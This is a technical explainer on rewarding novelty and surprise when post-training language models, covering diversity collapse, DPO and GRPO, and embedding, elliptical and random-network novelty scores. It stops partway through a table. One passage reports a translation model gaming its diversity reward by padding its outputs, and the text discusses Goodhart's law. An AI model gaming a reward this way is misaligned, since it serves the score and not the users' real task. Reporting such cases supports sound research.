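# Training language models on automatic measures of novelty and surprise

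## Why train on novelty, and how a score becomes a training signal

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pre-train the model to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They have it imitate good answers, train it on people's choices between two answers, or reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums. Post-training usually improves each individual answer, but it also tends to make the answers to a given prompt more alike, which is a problem for someone who wants ten different ideas for a story.

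One proposed remedy is to reward difference directly. A program scores each answer for novelty or surprise without a human reading it, and training uses that score alongside a measure of quality.

### Evidence that post-training narrows answers

Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on people's preferences, made models' answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts.

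The best-known recent evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and converted every answer into an embedding, a vector that tends to lie close to those of texts with similar meanings. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same self-help motto word for word.

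Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 is less bad than it looks. Random pairs of answers to different prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs share no topic. The researchers therefore picked out pairs of Hivemind answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Some of the original effect remains after this correction, since ordinary same-prompt pairs in the Hivemind data exceed 0.8 two to three times as often. The researchers also tested fifteen newer models and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. Nobody yet has a matched set of human answers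 for comparison, and people also compare time to a river.

A similarity figure for a finished model does not reveal which stage of training produced it. For that one needs the same model before and after. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama-3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it. They collected 1,500 answers from each model to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model came fairly close to an even spread. The post-trained versions leaned heavily towards 7, and their distance from an even spread was roughly ten times the base model's or worse. (The base model's most frequent answer was also 7, so post-training exaggerated a bias that was already there.)

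Their poetry contests are more relevant, though small, with four topics and five poems per topic from the base model and from each of two post-trained versions. Human judges picked a base-model poem as the most original on all four topics, but never picked one as the most pleasant. Across the contests, the judges' general preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. If that pattern holds more widely, a training signal built from people's preferences would barely reward originality.

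In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity at each stage of post-training. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, over 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Imitation means supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO is a form of training on preference pairs, explained below.

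| Olmo 3 version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reward training is therefore at best an incomplete explanation for why models become repetitive. In the Think version, nearly all the loss of variety came from imitating the output of two teacher models. RL-Zero kept its variety but was less accurate, as its variants got 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems right at the first attempt, against 93% for Think.

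Some of the lost variety was also not worth keeping, because wrong answers can differ in more ways than right ones. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the fall remained on an instruction-following test and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% on one of the coding tests. The loss of variety in creative writing can't be explained this way. The post-trained Think model beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons by an automatic judge, but the embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Over the same training, the variety of its word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so counting distinct phrases would have shown an increase in diversity.

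### Probability, reward and the KL penalty

The probability a language model assigns to a text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.18. For any prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a distribution over responses $y$. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write its distribution as $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, often a copy of the policy from before training. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number assigned to a response.

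In the usual formulation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

The first term is the average reward of what the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so it grows when the policy often writes things that the reference model would seldom write. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away. The best possible policy under this objective has a short formula:

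$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

Much of the trouble comes from the exponential. Suppose the reference model assigns two poems the same probability, but one gets 0.1 more reward. The optimal policy writes the higher-reward poem 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.01$. An answer that the reference model gives a thousand times less often than its most likely answer needs a reward about $6.9\beta$ higher to become equally likely under the optimal policy.

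In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) observed this pressure in models trained on multiple-choice questions where one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, was always the right answer. Models that learned by imitation chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This preference carried over to free-form answers. With more training steps or a weaker KL penalty, the models also got worse at arguing the other side on request. (The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

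The KL penalty is a common defence against collapse, and Rafailov and colleagues list preserving diversity among its purposes. But the reference model usually comes from the imitation stage, and a penalty for leaving an already narrow distribution cannot widen it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to maximising average reward itself, which would explain why collapse persists under careful tuning. RL-Zero kept 93% of its diversity with no KL penalty, but this does not clearly contradict that explanation, because a right-or-wrong reward gives all correct answers the same score and those models were still far from getting everything right.

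### Novelty, surprise and value

Most work on machine creativity starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising and valuable". Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) quote this definition in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* and observe that ordinary training does not directly maximise any of the three qualities. *Pron vs Prompt* (2024) turned the definition into a scoring sheet for literary experts, grouping novelty and surprise under originality and scoring value separately as attractiveness. Scoring value separately matters for training because a string of random characters is new and surprising but has no value.

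Boden also distinguishes what is new to its maker from what is new in history. In training, this distinction becomes a choice of comparison set, the texts against which a program measures novelty. A response can be new compared with seven other samples for the same prompt but similar to texts already in a library.

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that the two terms, which people use almost interchangeably, should be kept distinct because they require different mechanisms. Detecting novelty involves searching memory for earlier instances. Surprise comes from a mismatch between an expectation and what happens, and needs no such search. As they put it, something "can be unanticipated without being un-experienced". *Novelty is not surprise* draws a similar distinction in a study of human decisions, treating novelty as how rarely a state has occurred and surprise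 as how unexpected it is under a learned model of the world.

For text, a novelty score needs a comparison set, and a surprise score needs a model that makes predictions. The two scores can diverge during a single training run. Suppose the policy is asked for a metaphor about time and gives eight answers, seven comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The thief answer is novel within the group. If training rewards it until all eight answers compare time to a thief, none is novel within the group anymore, but each is still as surprising to the frozen reference model as the first thief answer was.

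Both kinds of score can be unsupervised, which here means that a program computes them from the text, an embedding model or a language model's probabilities, and no person rates the output. (Human judgements may have gone into the embedding model earlier.) Unsupervised scores are attractive mainly because they save human effort. West and Potts needed 720 human comparisons to rank fifteen poems on each of four topics. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts. At eight responses per prompt, a single pass would produce 840,000 texts, which is too many for a panel of readers to rate but feasible for an embedding model to score.

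### Counting distinct answers

Anyone who trains on such a score also needs a separate way to tell whether the answers became more varied. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark made for this purpose. It has 1,100 prompts that invite many answers, 100 written by hand and 1,000 taken from real ChatGPT conversations. The model answers each prompt ten times, independently. A classifier then groups the ten answers, putting two together unless a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. For example, a story retold with new character names does not count as new. The number of groups is the distinct score, from 1 to 10.

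Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labelled themselves. In the main text, they report that it agreed with human labels on 79% of held-out pairs, but the appendix gives 71%. At either rate, a small difference in distinct scores may be due to classifier error.

The second score, utility, brings in quality. A reward model rates each answer, and a calibration step converts the rating to a scale from 1 to 10. An answer that repeats an earlier group earns zero. Later answers also count for less, on the assumption that after each answer the user asks for another with probability $p = 0.8$:

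$$U = \sum_{i\ \text{new}} w_i\,u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{\,k-1}}$$

where $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, $k$ is the number of answers, and the sum skips repeats. With ten answers the first carries 22.4% of the weight and the tenth 3.0%. A model that gives one perfect answer ten times therefore scores 2.24 out of 10. If its second answer is also new and perfect the score rises to 4.03, but if the new idea arrives only at the tenth attempt the score is 2.54. Utility is thus partly a measure of how early variety shows up.

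The published results cover models released up to early 2025 and are useful now for showing how the two scores diverge. The distinct score alone gives full credit to varied answers even when they are poor. GPT-4o had 2.88 distinct answers in ten and a utility of 3.27. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, had 6.74 distinct answers but a utility of only 2.81. Gemma-2-2B had 5.66 distinct answers and the highest utility of the twenty models, 4.63.

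When answers are either right or wrong, builders use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@10. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 50% at pass@1, but it scores 99.9% at pass@10. The gap measures useful diversity, meaning variety that finds solutions. In the Olmo 3 study, the Instruct version scored lower than Think on a coding test at pass@1 (81.2 to 87.7) but higher at pass@16 (98.2 to 95.7). Pass@k doesn't reward variety among correct answers, so five different correct proofs count for no more than one proof copied five times.

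These measures also help determine whether to retrain a model at all, because prompting is a simpler alternative. When Zhang and colleagues left earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. A standing instruction to be novel barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a prompt across twelve topics and fifteen models, and all five raised diversity as measured by embeddings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 at best, which could be due to chance.

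Jiang and colleagues want training to be part of the solution because it requires nothing of the user. Schaeffer and colleagues fairly object that the Hivemind study demonstrates no training fix that works. Still, asking for another answer helps only one person in one conversation. If a thousand people each ask once, most will get the model's most probable answer. Giving them more varied answers requires changing the model's output distribution or the hidden prompts that a provider adds.

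### Two routes from a score to the model

A score can enter training by weighting examples that already exist, or by rewarding text that the policy has just written.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the usual vehicle for the first route. It works from a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and it needs no separate reward model. Write $s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how much likelier a response is under the policy than under the reference model, on a logarithmic scale. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the objective above is then

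$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with most force on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. A builder who wants novelty can multiply each pair's loss by a weight, so that pairs with an unusual preferred response count for more.

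For the second route many builders use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, a program scores them, and each response gets an advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

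Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give novelty a large influence even when its weight is small, if nothing else in the group varies. If all eight responses in a group are correct and each earns 1, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Adding a novelty bonus that ranges from 0 to 0.01 creates small differences in reward, which the division scales up until they affect the update about as strongly as the difference between right and wrong answers would in a mixed group.

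On the first route, training can favour nothing stranger than what is already in the collection, which the builder can read beforehand. On the second route, the policy can write new text to suit the score, including text that the score's designers did not anticipate. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, distance between embeddings may track originality well enough among texts that people wrote for their own reasons, but much less well among texts that an optimiser selected for that distance.

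The two routes can overlap. A builder can run DPO in rounds, sampling new pairs from the current policy each time and using a program to pick the winners by score. The policy then trains on its own recent outputs, so the risk of the second route returns, but more slowly.

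## Building a novelty score from embeddings or word overlap

A novelty score measures how far a response is from some other texts. Building one requires choosing how to represent each text, which texts to compare the response with, and how to combine the distances into one number. Two scores called "embedding novelty" can differ in all three choices and rank the same responses differently.

### Representing the text

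The cheapest representation is a list of the text's n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number:

$$\text{distinct-}n(S) = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in } S}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams in } S}$$

Distinct-2 is the number of different bigrams (two-word runs) in a set of answers divided by the total number of bigrams. Ten identical answers, each with ten different bigrams, have a distinct-2 of 10/100, or 0.1. The value would be 1 if no bigram occurred twice. BLEU measures n-gram overlap, and translation researchers use it to compare a machine's output with a human translation. Self-BLEU uses BLEU to compare an answer with each of the other answers and averages the results. A builder can use one minus Self-BLEU as a reward, which is higher when the answers overlap less.

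Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, tried both as GRPO rewards for a model that translates literature. Their distinct-2 reward measures how much each translation adds to its group $G$:

$$R_i = \text{clip}\big(0.5 + 5\,[\,\text{distinct-}2(G) - \text{distinct-}2(G \setminus i)\,],\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

In early experiments, the model raised its diversity reward by writing much longer translations. For example, if eight translations contain the same ten bigrams and one of them adds ten more that appear nowhere else, the longer translation scores 0.90 and the others 0.36, regardless of what the extra words mean. The researchers added a penalty equal to the absolute logarithm of the length ratio, so a translation twice or half as long as the human one loses 0.7 before weighting.

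N-gram counts also score a paraphrase as new. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow downstream" share no bigram but express the same idea. The Olmo 3 stories in the previous section showed this error on a large scale, since their word sequences were more varied but their embeddings were less varied. N-gram counts can also miss a real change. Changing one name in the last line of a detective story can make a different character the murderer while leaving nearly every bigram in place. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, trained mathematics models with novelty bonuses and came to doubt that varied wording is a useful target. Over successive rounds, their final model became more accurate while its wording became less varied.

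Sentence embeddings deal better with paraphrase. The usual distance between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is one minus their cosine similarity:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

This runs from 0 to 2. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) halve it in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* to keep it between 0 and 1, so a bonus weight copied from one paper to another may need rescaling.

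The main weakness of sentence embeddings is that their similarity depends mostly on topic. By Schaeffer and colleagues' figures, two different ideas about the same prompt are only about 0.3 apart, while answers to unrelated prompts are 0.8 to 0.9 apart. An off-topic answer will therefore usually get a higher novelty score than an on-topic answer with a new idea.

Embeddings also respond weakly to small factual details. A wrong date in a long essay barely moves the vector, even though it makes the essay inaccurate. The effect of style varies by embedding model, and a builder can measure it by embedding the same anecdote in two styles. Embedding models have a maximum input length, and text beyond the limit has no effect on the score.

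The policy's own hidden states are the third option. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, take the last layer's vectors $h$ and average them over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$\bar h(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(x, y_{1:t})$$

A model that can solve a problem may already represent the difference between two ways of solving it, which a general embedding model may not. Tuyls and colleagues tested the method before training anything. They sampled a large pool of answers to each problem, usually 6,400, picked the most dissimilar ones one at a time, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. Averaging the representations of all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using the last token's alone. For a 14-billion-parameter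 Qwen model, the method improved on random picking by over 50% on four of the task sets.

The weakest models gained nothing from it or did worse. It also didn't help when the pool was sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel in the hidden states but aren't right more often. If so, hidden states are no better than the other representations at distinguishing inventive answers from incoherent ones.

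Builders also have to choose which layer and which copy of the model to take hidden states from. In preliminary experiments, Punjwani and Goldblum got a cleaner signal from several middle layers than from the last layer alone. They used the live policy, while Tuyls and colleagues use the frozen model from before training. Using the live policy takes less compute, but its vectors shift as it learns, so the same text's novelty score can change from one week of training to the next.

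### Choosing what to compare with

The comparison set determines what "new" means. For example, a policy that has collapsed and always gives the same answer can get different novelty scores with different comparison sets.

| Comparison set | Meaning of "new" | Score of a policy with only one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other samples for the prompt | Unlike the model's other current answers | As low as possible |
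| Past outputs | Unlike what the model wrote earlier in training | Low once the memory holds a few copies |
| Human answers to the prompt | Unlike what people wrote | High indefinitely, if nobody wrote that answer |
| A training corpus | Unlike existing texts | High indefinitely, if the corpus has nothing similar |

Comparing samples with the two fixed sets can therefore reward originality without rewarding diversity. Someone who wants ten different story ideas from one prompt needs a score that compares each sample with the others.

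Sibling samples are also the easiest to use, because GRPO produces them anyway. Tuyls and colleagues score novelty in each batch without considering what the policy wrote in earlier ones. The drawback is that a policy can abandon an idea and later be rewarded for returning to it. For example, if most answers used to compare time to a river but now compare it to a thief, the river comparison counts as novel again.

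A memory of past outputs stops this cycle. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps one for each prompt. Punjwani and Goldblum instead tried a single buffer of the 4,096 most recent correct answers across all prompts. Their runs drew about 1,200 mathematics problems without repeats, so apart from siblings, the buffer held only answers to other problems. A geometry solution that arrived after many algebra solutions could look novel just because of its subject.

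In preference training, the memory can hold comparisons instead of answers. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a bonus for pairs of responses that differ from those in earlier comparisons. A pair counts as new if it is informative to the people or program collecting preferences, and even a dull pair can qualify.

Comparing an answer with human answers comes closest to what people usually mean by originality, but someone has to collect the human answers. With only thirty per prompt, many ordinary ideas will be missing from the collection and will look new. A bad answer can also look new because it is far from everything people wrote.

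Comparing a text with a large corpus comes closest to measuring what Boden calls historical novelty, which is whether an idea is new to everyone. The average distance to the corpus is useless for this because nearly all of the corpus is about something else, so the score has to use the closest match. An n-gram search finds copied sentences, and an embedding search might find the same idea in other words.

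### Combining the distances

Given a group of $G$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_G$, the two simplest scores are the mean distance to the others and the distance to the nearest one:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(e_i, e_j), \qquad n_i = \min_{j \neq i} d(e_i, e_j)$$

An example with four vectors of length 1 in a plane shows how the measures differ. Three of the vectors point almost the same way, at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, like three poems that compare time to a river. The fourth, at 90 degrees, is like a poem that compares time to a thief.

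| Score | 0° | 10° | 20° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.66 |
| Marginal contribution | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.40 |
| Marginal contribution, SetPO version | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.13 | 0.24 |

Without the thief, the three river poems would have mean distances between 0.015 and 0.038. Adding it raises all three means to at least 0.24, although the river poems are as alike as before and their nearest-neighbour distances don't change. It also changes how they rank. The poem at 0 degrees now has the highest mean of the three because it is farthest from the thief, the one new idea.

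How much this matters depends on how the score is used. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the shared part of the lift. If novelty were the only thing that varied in the reward, mean distance would give the thief poem an advantage of 1.71 and the river poems −0.30, −0.61 and −0.79. Nearest-neighbour distance would give the thief poem 1.73 and each river poem −0.58. The whole distortion remains if a builder sets a fixed threshold for novelty or compares scores between prompts.

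Nearest-neighbour distance can score an answer too low when only one other answer resembles it. Suppose a fifth answer also points to 90 degrees. Both thief poems now score 0, which is lower than the river poems, even though an idea shared by two answers in five isn't a cliché. Their mean distance to the other four answers would still be 0.62. A compromise is to average over the $k$ nearest neighbours, as Punjwani and Goldblum did with $k = 16$ in their buffer.

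The marginal contribution of an answer is the diversity of the whole set minus the diversity of the set without that answer. Wang and colleagues measure diversity as the mean distance over all pairs, $D(S)$, and replace negative contributions with zero:

$$r_i = \max\big(0,\ D(S) - D(S \setminus i)\big)$$

This looks like a different idea from mean distance, but a little algebra gives

$$D(S) - D(S \setminus i) = \frac{2}{G-2}\,\big(m_i - D(S)\big).$$

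Before negative values are set to zero, the marginal contribution is just the mean distance shifted and rescaled. GRPO's normalisation removes shifts and scales, so the two scores train the model differently only because of the cut at zero. The cut gives the three river poems the same score, so none of them gains by being farthest from the poem about the thief.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, use a nonlinear measure of diversity. They calculate each answer's average similarity to the others, $s_i$, and then average $-\log(1 + s_i)$ over the set. Each answer's bonus is again how much the measure changes when that answer is removed. This function is steepest where similarity is low, so the measure responds most to changes in answers that are already unusual. They prove that an answer's bonus falls whenever its similarity to any other answer rises. In the four-vector example, the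 order is the same as before, but the thief's lead is somewhat smaller.

### The elliptical bonus

Comparing each answer with every earlier one becomes slow as a memory grows. The elliptical bonus replaces the list of past answers with one matrix. If $h_1, \dots, h_k$ are the feature vectors so far, the bonus for a vector $h$ is

$$b(h) = \sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j h_j^\top.$$

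The matrix $\Sigma$, loosely called the covariance, measures how much the past answers point in each direction, and inverting it gives little weight to the directions they have used most. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the inverse finite in directions that no answer has used.

*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) presents the method as a continuous version of counting visits. Suppose every answer belonged to exactly one of 50 themes, and its vector had a 1 in that theme's place and 0 elsewhere. $\Sigma$ would then count the earlier answers in each theme, and the bonus for a theme with $n$ earlier answers would be $1/\sqrt{\lambda + n}$. With actual embeddings, each answer also adds to the count for similar directions.

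Some versions leave out the square root, including the one that Tuyls and colleagues use in training. They also add each answer to $\Sigma$ before scoring it, which keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, their version gives the four vectors in the example scores of 0.27, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.48. Taking the square root changes these to 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.69, so the thief's score goes from nearly double the others to about a third higher. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the square-root scores become 0.62, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.97.

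With real features, though, a very small $\lambda$ can make the score barely differ between answers. Eight answers in a space of 32 or more dimensions usually point in independent directions, so they would all get almost the same bonus. Tuyls and colleagues shrink their vectors to 32 dimensions in most training runs, using a new random projection at each step, and subtract the group's average vector first.

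The formula also gives a vector and its exact opposite the same bonus, because it measures whether earlier answers have used an axis, regardless of which end they were at.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed another way to avoid storing past outputs. They wanted to reward a program for reaching unfamiliar places in video games where it would almost never score its first points by chance.

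The method uses two small neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, so it turns each input into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor $\hat f$ learns to reproduce those numbers on the inputs met so far. The bonus is its remaining error:

$$b(z) = \lVert \hat f(z) - f(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is a game screen or, for text, the embedding or hidden state of an answer. On familiar inputs the predictor has had practice and its error is small. Burda and colleagues checked this with pictures of handwritten digits, and the error on a digit fell as they put more examples of it into the predictor's training data. On the game Montezuma's Revenge, a program with no reward except this bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms.

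Predicting the target network's random numbers avoids a problem with an earlier approach, which rewarded errors in predicting what would happen next in the game. A program with that reward can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static is unpredictable. The target network always gives the same output for the same input, so the predictor can learn it with enough training. Some of the predictor's error can still come from poor learning rather than novelty.

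Punjwani and Goldblum adapted the method to mathematics answers. They average each answer's hidden states at three depths of the model (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up). Each depth has its own target and predictor, both three-layer networks of width 512. The predictors take one training step each time the policy does. They receive the answer without its problem, and the same predictors are used for all problems, so an answer counts as novel if it differs from the answers they were trained on, regardless of the problem.

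The size of the bonus varies between tasks and shrinks as the predictor improves, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of its spread. Punjwani and Goldblum use the raw value. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out that bonuses are also uneven before the predictor has learned anything, because the random weights happen to give some answers a higher bonus than others.

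A large prediction error can also be a reason to distrust an answer's score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts the same kind of error from a reward model's scores to penalize unfamiliar answers. A small Llama model wrote 512 answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the answer with the highest score was correct 71.5% of the time. With the penalty, this rose to 81.1%. Among so many samples, the most unusual answers with high scores were often ones the reward model had overrated.

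Their experiment also suggests that the choice of target network matters. When they picked answers by prediction error alone, a predictor trained to match the reward model's internal features reached 79.8%, against 72.9% for one trained to match a random network. That test was about spotting bad answers, so the gap may not be as large for spotting original ones.

### Spread within a single text

Divergent semantic integration (DSI) needs no comparison set at all. Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, define it as the extent to which a story connects divergent ideas, and measure it by the average distance between the $n$ words of one text:

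$$\text{DSI} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(w_i, w_j)$$

The formula here divides by the number of word pairs, following the researchers' description of their procedure, although their printed equation divides by the number of words. The vectors $w_i$ come from BERT, an older language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so "bank" has different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank". In the researchers' example, a story about posting a letter to Mother about the grandchildren scores low, while one in which a grandmother sends a digital letter to an alien species to prevent another war scores high.

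By the definitions used so far, DSI measures neither novelty nor diversity, because a model that told the alien story every time would get the same high score each time. The formula also doesn't check whether the ideas belong together, so a list of unrelated words should score well too.

The correlation between DSI and human creativity ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.77 across writing tasks. It was highest for stories of about 60 words built around three given words, and 0.35 for superpower stories of about 440 words. Johnson and colleagues showed that length alone has little effect on the score beyond the first 30 to 200 words, and they suggest that readers of longer stories also judge qualities such as character and voice. In their length tests, average scores fell between 0.80 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. GRPO's normalisation would turn differences of 0.01 into full-sized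 advantages.

The metric uses BERT's sixth and seventh layers partly because they agreed well with human ratings, so people's judgements shaped it even though no person rates the text it scores. The metric's name also covers more than one calculation. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* describes averaging over successive words only, which measures the change from each word to the next but not how far a story moves from beginning to end.

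### Asking a trained classifier instead

All these scores treat similarity as a matter of degree. A classifier trained on human labels instead classifies two answers as having the same meaning or not. NoveltyBench uses such a classifier for evaluation, and the training method DARLING uses one in its reward. A score built this way is supervised, because the classifier learned from people the judgement that the reward depends on.

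In the four-vector example, a good classifier would put the three river poems in one group and the thief poem in another. Each poem's score could then be the share of the other poems that fall outside its group, which is one third for each river poem and 1 for the thief poem. The shared topic would no longer hide the differences between poems, and rewording alone would not raise a poem's score.

The drawback is that the classifier depends on its training labels. If it was trained on everyday prompts, it may not be able to tell whether two proofs use the same method. Its results can also be inconsistent. For example, it may match the poem at 0 degrees with the one at 10, and the one at 10 with the one at 20, but not the one at 0 with the one at 20. Whoever builds the score then needs a rule for forming groups.

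### Computing costs

For a group of eight answers, the vector arithmetic is negligible in all of these methods, and nearly all the time goes into running neural networks over text. An embedding model needs eight passes, one per answer. A classifier that reads both texts of a pair together needs up to 28, one per pair. Over the Olmo 3 reinforcement learning stage, the embedding model would need 840,000 passes and the classifier up to 2.9 million. N-gram scores don't need a neural network.

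Getting hidden states takes extra compute unless the training run already produces them. Tuyls and colleagues found that each training step took 1.37 times as long as usual, because the frozen model had to process every answer. A run with a KL penalty already does this to get the reference model's probabilities, so it would avoid the extra time.

The methods differ more in how they keep track of earlier text. A buffer of a few thousand vectors is easy to search. A billion passages stored as 768-number vectors take up about 3 terabytes at 32-bit precision, so comparing against a corpus requires an approximate search index. The elliptical bonus stores a single matrix that stays the same size however many answers are added. For 512-dimensional features, the matrix is 512 by 512.

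Random network distillation stores only the two networks. *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (2025) calls it low-overhead because it needs no lookup of earlier outputs. But Yu and colleagues warn that continually retraining the predictor can take noticeable time and memory in practice.

There is little evidence yet that the more elaborate scores improve results enough to justify their complexity. Punjwani and Goldblum compared three of them on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training one model with the bonus and a second on the first's correct answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 48.9% with random network distillation, 48.1% with the elliptical bonus and 47.4% with nearest neighbours, compared with 45.6% for ordinary training without a bonus. The random-network version also used different layers from the other two, so the choice of features may explain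 part of its small lead over them.

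## Building a surprise score from a model's probabilities

A surprise score uses a language model's probabilities instead of a comparison set, and calculating them takes one pass through the scoring model. But a simple surprise score ranks random characters above any poem, because random characters are about the most improbable text possible.

### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Since token probabilities multiply, the surprisal of a text is a sum over its $T$ tokens:

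$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each extra token increases the sum or leaves it unchanged, so a reward based on the total favors longer text. A hundred tokens at probability 0.5 add up to about 69 nats, even if the text is dull. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, and a perplexity of 5 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among five equally likely tokens.

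Suppose the scoring model has read the word "Time" and the policy continues the sentence in one of three ways. The probabilities here are invented.

| Continuation | Token probabilities | Average surprisal | Perplexity | Highest single token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
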